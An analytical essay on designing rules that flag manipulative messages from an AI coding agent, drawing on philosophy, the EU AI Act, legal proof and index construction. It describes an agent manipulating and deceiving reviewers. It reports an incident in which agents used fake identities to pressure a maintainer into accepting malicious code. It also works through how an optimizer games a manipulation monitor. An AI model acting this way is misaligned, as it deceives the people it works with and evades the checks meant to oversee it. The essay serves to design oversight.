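If every axis has counterexamples, manipulation may have no feature that all cases share. Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that it works either by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, which covers cases of pressure. Felicia Ackerman went further in 1995, connecting manipulation with several features, including deceptiveness, pressure and shrewdness, and arguing that no single one is necessary or sufficient.

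Applied to the four axes, Ackerman's view would rule out the all-of rule, because no single axis is necessary, and the any-of rule, because no single axis is sufficient. Counting rules and weighted scores would remain possible. Shlomo Cohen (2025) defends a similar view but adds that many of the features vary in degree and that there is no clear boundary between manipulative and other influence. On that account, anyone who sets a cut-off is deciding where to draw the line.

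Some writers on digital ethics describe manipulation as influence that meets some or all of a list of criteria. Cardiff University calls this the "laundry list" approach and raises several objections. A list does not explain why its items are all forms of the same thing. Two cases may match different halves of the list and have nothing in common, so it is unclear why both deserve the same moral response. This matters if a regulator intends to ban and punish them. Lists also make poor instructions for designers, because being more transparent may conflict with preventing harm.

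Noggle (2025) tries to supply the missing common element by proposing that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. On this account, trickery leads people into a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure leads them to act against their better judgment. This would cover message A if the reviewer believes the security check should stay and gives in anyway, but not if the reviewer calmly decides that avoiding embarrassment is worth the risk. It is still an open question whether manipulative pressure generally works by making people act against their better judgment.

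The objection to lists matters more to a philosopher than to a company that has to filter messages. Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough if it identifies the forms that governments should regulate. A company can also justify each item separately, blocking threats because they intimidate reviewers and messages that bury drawbacks because they mislead them. But it cannot leave the rule at "some or all", because with four criteria "some" could mean one, two or three. For the coding agent, these choices flag four, three and two messages respectively.

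### The EU's prohibition

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act requires every condition to hold, but it is less rigid than the all-of rule in the example because each of the four conditions in the European Commission's guidelines contains alternatives. There are three activities and three kinds of technique (subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive), the distortion can be the objective or the effect, and the harm can be actual or reasonably likely, so 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations satisfy the rule. Some conditions are also stricter than they sound. The distortion must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made. There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the distortion and from the distortion to the harm.

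The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices describe the intent of a provider or deployer to distort behaviour as "a sufficient, but not a necessary, condition", because the effect alone is enough. They also say that nobody needs to intend the harm. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), however, suggests that one could read the guidelines as permitting manipulation that is not intended to cause harm, for example when it benefits the user. Beneficial manipulation escapes the prohibition because significant harm is absent and unlikely, and good intentions would not exempt a system that was reasonably likely to cause such harm.

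The drafting history supports this reading. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, lawmakers added the word "effect" so that the ban would also cover systems that nobody intended to distort behaviour. The Commission applies the word "purposefully" to techniques that are designed to undermine free choice or "objectively aim" to do so. Its guidelines cite Carroll and colleagues for the point that a system can learn such techniques from its training data, whatever its provider intended. They exempt merely incidental manipulation, if the provider has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which could decide differently.

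Covertness is not strictly necessary either. Subliminal techniques are covert, but the Commission also includes manipulative techniques that people notice yet cannot control or resist. Harm has to be significant, which depends on factors such as how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort usually don't count as significant.

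For the coding agent, these conditions could reverse the all-of rule's verdicts. Message A might meet all of them if the pressure was hard enough to resist, since removing a security check from payment software could foreseeably cost customers a lot of money. Message B may well not meet them, because its drawback costs only the company, and only some money. The company would have more freedom while developing the agent, because the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

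Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change point (a). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent website's list of the changes, shows two additions to Article 5 prohibiting AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026) reported in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that both have applied since 2 December 2026.

The additions require intent for deployers but not always for providers. In the official text on EUR-Lex, a provider may not place a system on the market if its intended purpose is to produce the material, or if producing it is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using the system for the purpose of producing such material.

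### A failed attempt

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, discovered that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the most serious case, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

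Under a rule that requires every condition to hold and counts only harm that occurred, the attempt was not manipulative. The maintainer would have given the same answer without the pressure, so the counterfactual test that Carroll and colleagues cite finds little or no harm. If the maintainer had given in, the same messages could have been judged manipulative. AISI notes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A harm score based on outcomes would therefore partly measure how alert the maintainer was, and careful maintainers would make the agent look safer than it is.

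Scoring the harm that was likely when the agent acted avoids this problem. The Commission's phrase "reasonably likely" works this way, although the article itself is less clear about failed attempts. Distortion need only be the objective, which fits a failed attempt, but the article also includes the words "causing them to take a decision", and the maintainer took no such decision. The Commission reads the provision broadly, saying that effects need not have fully materialised if they are likely or if the system is capable of producing them.

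The other axes are easier to assess here than in message A. The maintainer could see the pressure but not that an AI agent was behind the identities, so covertness was probably high. The agent was trying to complete its assigned task, which suggests intent, although AISI could not say for certain when the agent understood that it was affecting the real world. AISI also stresses that it observed few such events, under unusual conditions. They do not show how often agents behave this way, but one failed attempt is enough to show the problem with requiring actual harm for a verdict of manipulation.

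### Four probable conditions

A score of 0.6 for harm expresses a degree of harm, which is different from a 60% chance that the message is harmful. Assessors also have to deal with chances, because they can be unsure whether a score really reaches its cut-off. Suppose the company's assessor is 80% sure of this for each of message B's four scores. If the four judgments are independent, the probability that all of them are right is

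0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41.

The assessor has good grounds for each condition, yet B more probably fails the all-of rule than satisfies it.

If the conditions are not independent, the joint probability can be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Among 100 messages like B, each condition would fail in 20. If the same 20 messages fail every condition, the other 80 meet all four. If no message fails more than one condition, 80 messages fail one and only 20 meet all four. Conditions that tend to hold together raise the joint probability above what independence would give. Intent and incentive may both rest on the same causal path from the message to the agent's reward. If they always held or failed together, there would in effect be three independent conditions, with a joint probability of 51%, which is enough to move B from probably not manipulative to probably manipulative.

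Legal scholars call this difficulty the conjunction paradox, which the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). In a civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that each element of a claim is more likely true than not. Two independent elements that are each 70% likely both pass, but their joint probability is only 49%. If the court required more than 50% for the whole claim, a plaintiff with four equally probable, independent elements would have to prove each to more than 84%. Claims would become very hard to win merely because lawmakers had divided them into many elements.

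Cohen concluded that legal proof does not follow the ordinary rules of probability and proposed a different scale for evidential support, on which a combined claim is as well supported as its weakest part. A claim with four equally well-supported elements would then be no weaker than any one of them.

Edward Cheng's *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (2013) keeps ordinary probability but has the court compare the plaintiff's account with each rival account separately. For message B, the account on which all four conditions hold has a probability of 41%. An account on which only harm is missing has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 10%, and the same is true of an account on which only one of the other conditions is missing. The full account is accepted because it is four times as likely as its nearest rival.

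But B is cleared if any condition fails. The rival accounts have a combined probability of 59%, so a company that followed Cheng's method for many messages like B would be wrong more often than right. Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo (2019), in *Relative Plausibility and Its Critics*, avoid the multiplication by having courts judge whole explanations instead of assigning a probability to each element. This suits cases in which the conditions support one another. If an assessor learns that the agent buried the drawback because earlier reviewers had rejected changes when they saw it, that explanation bears on intent, covertness and incentive together.

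The company has to decide whether its standard of proof applies to each condition or to the whole verdict. B is flagged if each condition only has to be more likely than not. If the standard applies to the whole verdict and the judgments are independent, B is cleared, because the probability that all the conditions hold is only 41%. Applying the standard to each condition may be good enough when a flag only sends the message to a second reviewer, but a penalty based on a 41% probability is hard to defend.

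### What imperfect tests do to the rule

Even if the company knows exactly which conditions matter, its tests will sometimes get them wrong. Suppose the test for each axis is 90% accurate, whether or not the condition is met, and that errors on different axes are independent. The all-of rule flags a message only if all four tests come out positive:

| Message | Conditions really met | Chance that the all-of rule flags it |
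|---|---|---|
| B, middling | 4 | 0.9⁴ = 66% |
| A, open pressure | 3 | 0.9³ × 0.1 = 7% |
| C, hidden but harmless | 2 | 0.9² × 0.1² = 0.8% |
| D, honest | 1 | 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.09% |

The rule misses about a third of the messages it is meant to catch, because a single false negative clears a message. Each test would have to be about 97.4% accurate for the rule to catch 90% of them. If each test were right 57% of the time, roughly the accuracy of Google DeepMind's judge on its harder examples, the rule would catch only 11%.

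In return, the rule wrongly flags only 7% of messages that lack exactly one condition, and far fewer of those that lack more. With the same tests, the any-of rule would flag 34% of messages that meet no condition. This supports requiring every condition when a wrong verdict is very costly, as with the AI Act's highest fines.

A low error rate can still produce many errors if near misses are common. Suppose the agent sends 100 messages that meet all four conditions and 900 that meet exactly three. The rule correctly flags about 66 of the first group and wrongly flags about 66 of the second, so half of its flags are wrong. Flagging message A is one of these errors under the rule, although the company would probably be glad to have stopped the threat.

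Errors may also be correlated, especially if one language model scores all four axes. The rule could then catch from 60% of the messages that meet every condition, if each test misses different ones, to 90%, if all four tests miss the same ones. It could also wrongly flag up to 10% of the messages that lack one condition. The company therefore needs to know how often its tests fail together as well as how accurate each one is, and it can find out only by checking all four scores on the same messages.

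## Setting weights, counts and cut-offs

A company that doesn't want one low score to clear a message can let high scores on some axes make up for low scores on others. It then has to decide how much weight to give each axis and how high the total must be for a verdict of "manipulative".

### Weights as exchange rates

The weighted score of a message is

w₁ × intent + w₂ × covertness + w₃ × harm + w₄ × incentive,

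where the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, a message with 0.1 less covertness and 0.1 more harm gets the same total, so the lower covertness pays for the extra harm. If harm has twice the weight of covertness, the same extra harm requires 0.2 less covertness. The ratio of two weights is therefore an exchange rate. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines such a trade-off as how much someone must gain on one objective to compensate for achieving less on another.

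The rate at which weights trade one score against another is easier to judge in everyday units. Suppose the company scores covertness by the share of reviewers who miss the agent's tactic, and harm by financial loss, with €1 million scoring 1. Under equal weights, a tactic that one more reviewer in ten notices can lose the company €100,000 more and still get the same combined score. Someone who agreed to equal weights might well object to that trade-off.

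Giving harm a weight of 0.4 and the other axes 0.2 each changes the totals to 0.74 for A, 0.60 for B, 0.50 for C and 0.28 for D. With the cut-off still at 0.55, the rule now flags A and B but no longer flags C, the hidden push towards a harmless choice.

### Asking people for weights

People asked how important each axis is can't give a definite answer until they know its scale. Suppose the company restricts the agent to smaller payments and lowers the loss that scores 1 from €1 million to €100,000. A loss of €60,000 used to score 0.06 and now scores 0.6. To keep the same trade-off between euros lost and covertness, the company has to divide the ratio of harm's weight to covertness's weight by ten.

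People who think harm is very important will probably give it the same rating even if the range of possible harm changes. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* describes two experiments in which weights based on direct ratings of importance did not change with the range of possible outcomes, although a wider range should have led to a higher weight.

In swing weighting, an assessor weights each axis by how much a rise across its full range matters. The assessor imagines a message that scores 0 on every axis and picks the axis on which a rise to 1 would be worst. The assessor gives that rise 100 points and rates the same rise on the other three axes against it. If harm gets 100 points and the others get 50 each, dividing by the total of 250 gives a weight of 0.4 for harm and 0.2 for each of the others. The assessor has to know what the ends of each scale stand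 for, such as a loss of €1 million or a tactic that nobody notices.

The company can also infer the weights from an assessor's judgements of paired cases. It shows the assessor message B and a variant in which harm is 0.4 instead of 0.6, then raises the variant's covertness until the assessor finds the two equally manipulative. If covertness must rise by 0.4 (to 1.0) to offset the 0.2 drop in harm, then harm has twice the weight of covertness. Three such comparisons, each linking a new axis to one already compared, determine all four weights. A fourth can test whether the assessor's answers are consistent.

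Some assessors will find it easier to say which of two messages is worse. Each such answer limits the possible weights. Anyone who judges B more manipulative than C has to accept that

0.5 × harm weight + 0.2 × incentive weight > 0.3 × intent weight + 0.4 × covertness weight.

If the other three weights are equal, harm must weigh more than each of them.

Sometimes no set of weights fits all of an assessor's answers. The assessor may accept 0.1 more harm in return for 0.2 less covertness when the harm is slight, but refuse the same exchange when the harm is severe. A weighted score applies one exchange rate at every level of harm, so it can't reproduce both answers.

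### Setting the cut-off from the cost of errors

The company also needs to justify the cut-off of 0.55, and it can do so by weighing the consequences of wrong verdicts. To identify wrong verdicts, it needs something to check them against, such as the findings of a panel that thoroughly investigates a sample of messages.

Suppose a false alarm costs €100, mostly for a second reviewer's time, and a miss costs €900 on average. If a message has a probability p of being manipulative, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × €100 and letting it through has an expected cost of p × €900. Flagging is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

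p ≥ 100 / (100 + 900) = 0.10.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this threshold for the case in which only wrong verdicts cause losses. At this threshold, the company should flag many messages that are probably not manipulative. Elkan gives the example of refusing a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate. For a regulator imposing a fine, wrongly punishing a company may be the worse error. If punishing an innocent company is nine times as bad as letting a guilty one go, the threshold is 0.90.

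Since a weighted score is not a probability, the company still has to find out how its scores relate to the panel's findings. Suppose the panel's sample gives these results for the equally weighted mean:

| Mean score | Share of manipulative messages | Share of other messages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | 5% | 60% | 0.08 |
| 0.35 to below 0.45 | 10% | 20% | 0.5 |
| 0.45 to below 0.55 | 20% | 12% | 1.7 |
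| 0.55 to below 0.65 | 30% | 6% | 5 |
| 0.65 or above | 35% | 2% | 17.5 |

The probability also depends on how common manipulation is. If 3% of 10,000 messages are manipulative, 300 are manipulative and 9,700 are not. The range from 0.55 to 0.65 then contains 90 manipulative messages and 582 others, so a message in this range is 13% likely to be manipulative, which is above the 10% threshold. The range just below contains 60 manipulative messages and 1,164 others, so the probability there is only 5%. The cut-off should therefore be 0.55.

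If 10% of messages were manipulative, the same calculation would lower the cut-off to 0.45. If only 1% were, it would raise the cut-off to 0.65, and message B, which scored 0.60, would pass even though the message was the same.

With manipulation at 3%, the cut-off of 0.55 catches 195 of the 300 manipulative messages and causes 776 false alarms, so four out of five flags are wrong. It is still the cheapest of the three cut-offs:

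| Cut-off | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1,940 | 45 | €234,500 |
| 0.55 | 776 | 105 | €172,100 |
| 0.65 | 194 | 195 | €194,900 |

The company may not know the cost of a miss or the frequency of manipulation very well. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) point out that costs and frequencies affect the best decision only through one ratio, in which each group's frequency is multiplied by the cost of misjudging it. If manipulation turns out to be a third as common as assumed but misses are three times as costly, the best cut-off stays about the same.

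People can easily get the costs wrong by measuring them from different starting points. Elkan found this mistake in a widely available German bank loan dataset. Its table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 to refusing one who would have defaulted, but the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. The company would make a similar mistake if it counted the second reviewer's time only when a flag was wrong. Correct flags take up that time too, so flagging always costs €100, and the threshold becomes 100/900, or about 11%. In this example, the correction leaves all three cut-offs unchanged.

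A test sample can also mislead if it contains far more manipulation than the agent's daily work. In a sample with equal numbers of manipulative and other messages, a score between 0.55 and 0.65 would mean an 83% probability of manipulation, compared with 13% in daily work. Elkan gives a formula for converting one figure into the other, but it works only if the make-up of each group of messages is the same in both settings and only their proportions differ.

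### The geometric mean

Instead of adding the scores, the company can multiply them and take the fourth root of the product, which gives their geometric mean. For message A this is

(0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8)^(1/4) = 0.1296^(1/4) = 0.60.

| Message | Equal weights | Harm counts double | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, open pressure | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| B, middling | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C, hidden but harmless | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
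| D, honest | 0.325 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

A low score lowers the total but doesn't decide the verdict by itself. C's harm score of 0.1 brings it below the cut-off of 0.55, but A stays above the cut-off despite its low covertness score, which kept it from being flagged under the all-of rule. The geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean, and the two are equal only when all four scores are the same, as in B. So at the same cut-off, the geometric mean never flags a message that the arithmetic mean doesn't.

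With a geometric mean, the exchange rate between two scores depends on the message. Multiplying one score and dividing another by the same factor leaves the total unchanged, so A would keep its total of 0.60 if its covertness doubled to 0.4 and its harm halved to 0.45. For small changes in A, 0.01 of covertness offsets about 0.045 of harm. In B, where the scores are equal, the rate is one to one.

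### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI) combines life expectancy, education and income per person into one number between 0 and 1 for each country. In 2010, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) switched from the arithmetic to the geometric mean of the three components to stop treating them as perfect substitutes. Herrero, Martínez and Villar (2010) had proposed the switch in *Improving the Measurement of Human Development*, a background paper for UNDP.

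UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) calculate Benin's Human Development Index (HDI) as 0.515, the geometric mean of its scores for health (0.628), education (0.396) and income (0.550). The arithmetic mean would have been 0.525. Within education, UNDP uses an arithmetic mean to combine adults' years of schooling with the years children can expect. This lets a high score on one measure fully offset a low score on the other, which UNDP considers right because many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are eager to enrol all their children. A company could likewise use an arithmetic mean to combine several measures of covertness, then a geometric mean to combine the four axes.

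Martin Ravallion, an economist then at the World Bank, objected to the exchange rates that the new formula implied. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he calculated that the loss of one year of life expectancy could be offset by about $9,000 of extra annual income per person in the richest countries, and by $0.51 in Zimbabwe, the poorest. A policy that raised annual income in Zimbabwe by $0.52 per person and shortened lives by a year would therefore raise the country's HDI. The switch to the geometric mean lowered the index's implied value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries.

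The cause was Zimbabwe's income, which was very close to the minimum on UNDP's scale. When one component of a geometric mean is near zero, a small rise in it has a large effect on the mean, while changes in the other components hardly matter. According to Ravallion's *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world’s worst Human Development Index?*, the country would have needed either a life expectancy of 154 years or an income of $240 per person to catch up with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which ranked just above it.

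Message A's covertness score could cause similar trouble. If one reviewer in ten missed the pressure, instead of one in five, the score would fall to 0.1 and A's total to 0.50, and the threat would no longer count as manipulation under the rule. In a survey of ten reviewers, one person's answer would make that difference. If nobody missed the pressure, the total would be zero, however harmful the change.

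UNDP deals with zeros in its inequality-adjusted index by adding one year to everyone's schooling when it measures inequality. The company could set a minimum for each score, but then the minimum may decide the verdict. A completely open version of A would score 0.50 and pass with a minimum of 0.1, but would score 0.56 and fail with a minimum of 0.15.

The HDI also measures good things, whereas the four axes measure bad ones. The geometric mean gives the most influence to the lowest score. In the HDI, that is the component that most needs improvement, but for a message it is the axis on which the message is least objectionable. Extra harm also counts for less when harm is already severe. The company can reverse this by subtracting each score from 1, taking the geometric mean and subtracting the result from 1. A then gets 0.80, B 0.60, C 1.00 and D 0.495. C gets the maximum solely because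 its covertness score is 1.0. The ordinary geometric mean is a softer version of the all-of rule, and the reversed one is a softer version of the any-of rule.

Francisco Rodríguez, a defender of the HDI, replied that the exchange rates were irrelevant to the index. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that Rodríguez had also faulted the old index for its constant exchange rates, which would make no sense if the rates were irrelevant. Likewise, a company that chooses the geometric mean for the coding agent's scores because it dislikes one-for-one compensation has to defend the exchange rates that the geometric mean produces.

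However, better exchange rates do not guarantee better results. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that the kind of index Ravallion preferred has more sensible exchange rates than the HDI but produces less sensible rankings. The company should therefore check the exchange rates and also the verdicts on messages it already understands.

UNDP's labels for countries also depend on cut-offs. It calls development "high" from 0.700, a value based on the distribution of countries' life expectancy, schooling and income between 2004 and 2013. Open Magazine's *What Does India’s New HDI Status Mean?* (2026) reported that India reached that category in December 2026 with a score of exactly 0.700. A score 0.001 lower would have left it in the "medium" category, and the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026). Cut-offs based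 on a distribution are convenient for grouping countries but unsuitable for judging manipulation. If the company flagged the top quarter of its scores, it would flag a quarter of its messages even when all of them were honest.

### Counting with two cut-offs

A counting rule avoids having to decide how much of one score makes up for a given amount of another. *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (Alkire and Foster, 2009) sets out the standard form of the method poverty researchers use. It has one cut-off for each dimension and another, k, for the number of dimensions in which someone must be deprived to count as poor. With d dimensions, k = 1 is the any-of rule and k = d is the all-of rule.

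Alkire and Foster find both the any-of rule and the all-of rule unsatisfactory when there are many dimensions. The any-of rule may classify most of the population as poor, including people whose single deprivation has nothing to do with poverty. The all-of rule excludes someone who lacks everything except good health. Earlier researchers had chosen numbers in between. A 1985 study of Britain required three deprivations out of 26, and a 2003 UNICEF report on children required two for extreme poverty.

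The dimensions can also have different weights, which Alkire and Foster regard as a value judgement that should be open to public scrutiny. In one of their schemes, one dimension gets half the total weight and the others share the rest. If the company gave harm a weight of 2 and the other three axes 2/3 each, a second cut-off of 2 would flag any message that meets the harm cut-off, and any that meets the other three. With a second cut-off slightly above 2, a message that meets the harm cut-off would also have to meet at least one of the others. Both versions flag A and B.

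Counting ignores how far each score is from its cut-off, so it can reverse the order that the mean would give. Suppose one message scores 0.5 for intent, covertness and harm and 0 for incentive, while another scores 1.0 for intent and covertness and 0.49 for harm and incentive. A rule that requires at least three scores to be at least 0.5 flags the first message, whose mean is 0.375, and clears the second, whose mean is 0.745.

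For comparisons between whole populations, Alkire and Foster recover some of the lost information with an adjusted headcount, which multiplies the share of people who are poor by the average share of dimensions in which those people are deprived. With a required count of three, two of the four messages, A and B, are flagged, so the share flagged is 1/2. A meets three of the four cut-offs and B meets all four, an average of 7/8, so the adjusted headcount is 1/2 × 7/8, or about 0.44. If A also became covert, the share flagged would stay the same, but the adjusted headcount would rise to 0.50.

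Another of their measures includes depth. In the version for messages, each score that meets its cut-off contributes its excess over 0.5, divided by the largest possible excess. The result for the four messages is 0.19, and it would rise to 0.20 if A's harm score rose from 0.9 to 1.0. The company could use such figures to see whether the agent's flagged messages are getting worse from month to month. The figures do not affect which messages the rule flags.

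Counting also cannot capture interactions between the axes. Permanyer and Riffe make this criticism of the Alkire–Foster method in *Multidimensional poverty measurement*. Suppose the company wants to flag messages that are intentional and covert, because they steer people in secret, and messages that are harmful and rewarded, because training will encourage more of them. It wants to clear messages that are only covert and harmful, which may be accidents, and messages that are only intentional and rewarded, which may be ordinary persuasion.

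No set of weights can do this. The weights of each of the two pairs the company wants to flag must add up to at least the cut-off k, so all four weights must total at least 2k. The weights of each of the two pairs it wants to clear must add up to less than k, so the same four weights must total less than 2k. The company would have to list the combinations it wants to flag one by one instead.

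## Working out how an optimizer would respond to each rule

So far, the agent's messages have stayed the same whichever rule the company chose. But the company may also train the agent on the verdicts, for instance by withholding the reward for any message its rule flags. Training then acts as an optimizer, a process that searches for behaviour that scores well under the rule. Messages that pass earn more reward, so the agent gradually sends more of them, and this doesn't require any understanding of what manipulation is.

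*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in testing language models, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in the benchmark's tasks 0.6% of the time, compared with 13.9% for a related model trained with reinforcement learning. The survey calls this difference suggestive, since it comes from a single family of models.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes such a response as a game. One player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants, and the other can then change an application at a cost. The paper's example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because this number is correlated with academic success. Parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread books.

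An applicant whom the rule already accepts has no reason to change anything. A rejected applicant gives up as little as possible to get accepted, provided acceptance is worth more than what they give up. For the coding agent, the equivalent quantity is the escape cost, which is the least an optimizer must give up to move a behaviour from "manipulative" to "not manipulative".

Keeping the rule secret is not a reliable defence. Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. In training, an optimizer learns one of those decisions from every reward it receives.

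### The shape of each boundary

Each rule divides the possible profiles into a flagged region and a permitted region. With only covertness and harm, these regions can be plotted on a square, with one score on each axis. The all-of rule, with cut-offs of 0.5, flags the top right quarter, so an optimizer can get a message permitted by lowering either score far enough. The any-of rule permits only the bottom left quarter, so if both scores are high, the optimizer has to lower both. Under the mean, a diagonal line separates the regions, and the optimizer can cross it by lowering one score a lot or both a little.

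With four axes, the cut-offs divide the space into 16 equal blocks. The all-of rule flags one block, the counting rule five and the any-of rule fifteen. The counting rule has a stepped boundary. The mean has a flat, slanted boundary and flags about 37% of the space. The geometric mean has a curved boundary, and an optimizer can always move a flagged message across it by bringing a single score close enough to zero.

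To turn these shapes into costs, suppose that each axis has a constant price per step and that changing one score leaves the others alone. The escape cost is then as follows:

- Under the all-of rule, it is the cost of bringing the cheapest axis below its cut-off.
- Under the any-of rule, it is the combined cost of doing this for every axis that meets its cut-off.
- Under a counting rule that requires k axes, a message that meets m cut-offs must bring m − k + 1 axes below them, and the optimizer picks the cheapest.
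- Under a weighted score, the optimizer divides each axis's price by its weight, starts with the axis where the result is lowest, and moves to the next one only when that score has reached zero.

### One profile, four escape costs

Suppose the agent has learned to send a kind of message that scores 0.8 on every axis. Lowering a score by 0.1 reduces the agent's reward by 4 points for intent, 1 for covertness, 6 for harm and 8 for incentive. The drop for covertness could be this small if most reviewers approve even when they notice the tactic. Incentive has the largest drop because lowering it means switching to messages that win fewer approvals.

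Lowering one score from 0.8 to just below 0.5 takes about three steps, with a total effort of 12 for intent, 3 for covertness, 18 for harm and 24 for incentive. An optimizer can escape the all-of rule by lowering only covertness, with an effort of 3. The counting rule requires three axes, so the optimizer has to lower two of the four below their cut-offs. Covertness and intent take the least effort, 15 in total. Under the any-of rule, it has to lower all four, which takes 57.

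The four scores add up to 3.2, and under the mean rule their sum has to fall below 2.2. The optimizer lowers covertness to zero, which removes 0.8 for 8 points, and gets the remaining 0.2 from intent for another 8, making a total of 16 points.

| Rule | Cheapest change | Harm afterwards | Escape cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-of | Covertness to just below 0.5 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Counting (three) | Covertness and intent to just below 0.5 | 0.8 | 15 |
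| Mean (0.55) | Covertness to 0, intent to just below 0.6 | 0.8 | 16 |
| Any-of | All four to just below 0.5 | just below 0.5 | 57 |

Only the any-of rule makes the optimizer reduce the harm. Under the all-of rule, the optimizer ends up writing something close to message A, a harmful request backed by pressure that the reviewer can see.

Changing the weights can change which scores the optimizer lowers. If harm has a weight of 0.4 and the other axes 0.2 each, the escape cost rises to 21.5. The optimizer still lowers covertness to zero, but then lowers harm to about 0.58 and leaves intent at 0.8. It lowers harm instead of intent once harm has more than 1.5 times the weight of intent, because harm costs 1.5 times as much to lower. That threshold doesn't depend on how serious an assessor thinks harm is, so even weights that reflect the assessor's views perfectly may leave harm unchanged. The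 company would then need to give harm a higher weight or add a veto.

An optimizer can escape a manipulation verdict much more easily under the geometric mean than under the ordinary mean. Lowering covertness to about 0.18 is enough, and takes about 6 units of effort. Escaping the reversed version, which gives the highest score the most influence, takes about 32 units, and the easiest way is to lower all four scores.

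The optimizer escapes a flag only if it gains enough by doing so. If a permitted message earns 10 points more than a flagged one, escaping is worthwhile under the all-of rule but not under counting, the mean or the any-of rule. If the difference is 20 points, escaping is worthwhile under every rule except the any-of rule.

A high escape cost is not enough to make a rule good, since nothing can escape a rule that flags every message. At the same prices, the four messages from the running example have these escape costs:

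| Message | All-of | Counting (three) | Mean (0.55) | Any-of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, open pressure | not flagged | 16 | 18 | 64 |
| B, middling | 1 | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| C, hidden but harmless | not flagged | not flagged | 2 | 21 |
| D, honest | not flagged | not flagged | not flagged | 32 |

Under the any-of rule, the optimizer would have to give up more reward to get the honest message D through than to get B or C through. D could pass only if it became less effective at winning approval, even though it wins approval with accurate test results. The optimizer might lose less reward by sending a slightly misleading message that stays below every cut-off.

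All these figures depend on prices that a company could only estimate. Hardt and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They based the costs on the revenue a spammer would lose by changing a message. Removing a link to malware, for example, would lose the spammer a lot of revenue because the message would no longer serve its purpose. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when the cost estimates were significantly wrong and spammers gamed the system only a little. Rough estimates may therefore be useful for the coding agent too, although a training process can try far more variations than a spammer.

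### Adding a required condition

A company worried about false alarms may want to add a fifth condition to the all-of rule, such as that the agent has used the same tactic on the same reviewer before. Adding a required condition can reduce false alarms, but it can never make the rule harder for an optimizer to evade.

To prove this, let P be the set of behaviours that the old rule permits and P′ the set that the new rule permits. Every behaviour in P fails at least one of the old conditions. It still fails that condition under the new rule, so it also belongs to P′. P′ therefore contains everything in P and possibly more. The escape cost is the lowest cost of reaching a permitted behaviour, and adding options to a set cannot raise the lowest cost in it:

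lowest cost of reaching P′ ≤ lowest cost of reaching P.

The proof assumes only that adding the new condition changes neither the old tests nor how much the agent loses by changing its behaviour. The loss per unit of change can vary, and the axes can depend on each other. In the example, if the agent can avoid the fifth condition by giving up 2 points, the minimum loss needed to escape the verdict falls from 3 points to 2. If avoiding it takes 10 points, the minimum stays at 3. Raising an existing cut-off has the same kind of effect because it also enlarges the permitted region.

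Under the any-of rule, by contrast, adding a condition can never make a verdict of manipulation easier to escape. Article 5 of the AI Act combines both rules. A provider can escape the prohibition by failing any one of its four conditions, but to fail a condition that lists alternatives, it must avoid all of them. Because lawmakers added the word "effect" to the condition on distortion, a provider can no longer avoid that condition just by having a different objective.

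Under the mean, adding an axis can raise or lower the escape cost. Suppose the fifth axis also scores 0.8, all five weights are equal and the cut-off stays at 0.55. If the new axis costs 1 point per step, like covertness, the escape cost falls from 16 to 12.5. If it costs 10 points per step, the escape cost rises to 26, because the optimizer has to lower intent much further.

The company could instead remove the condition that is easiest to avoid. If it removes covertness, the easiest way to escape the all-of rule is to avoid the intent condition, at 12 points. If it also removes intent, the easiest way is to avoid the harm condition, at 18. Alignment researchers call this a *nearest unblocked strategy*, because after developers rule out one undesirable behaviour, the optimizer finds a very similar one that the rule still permits. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs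 for User Feedback* (2024) reports that further safety training and filtering by judges reduced manipulation in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation.

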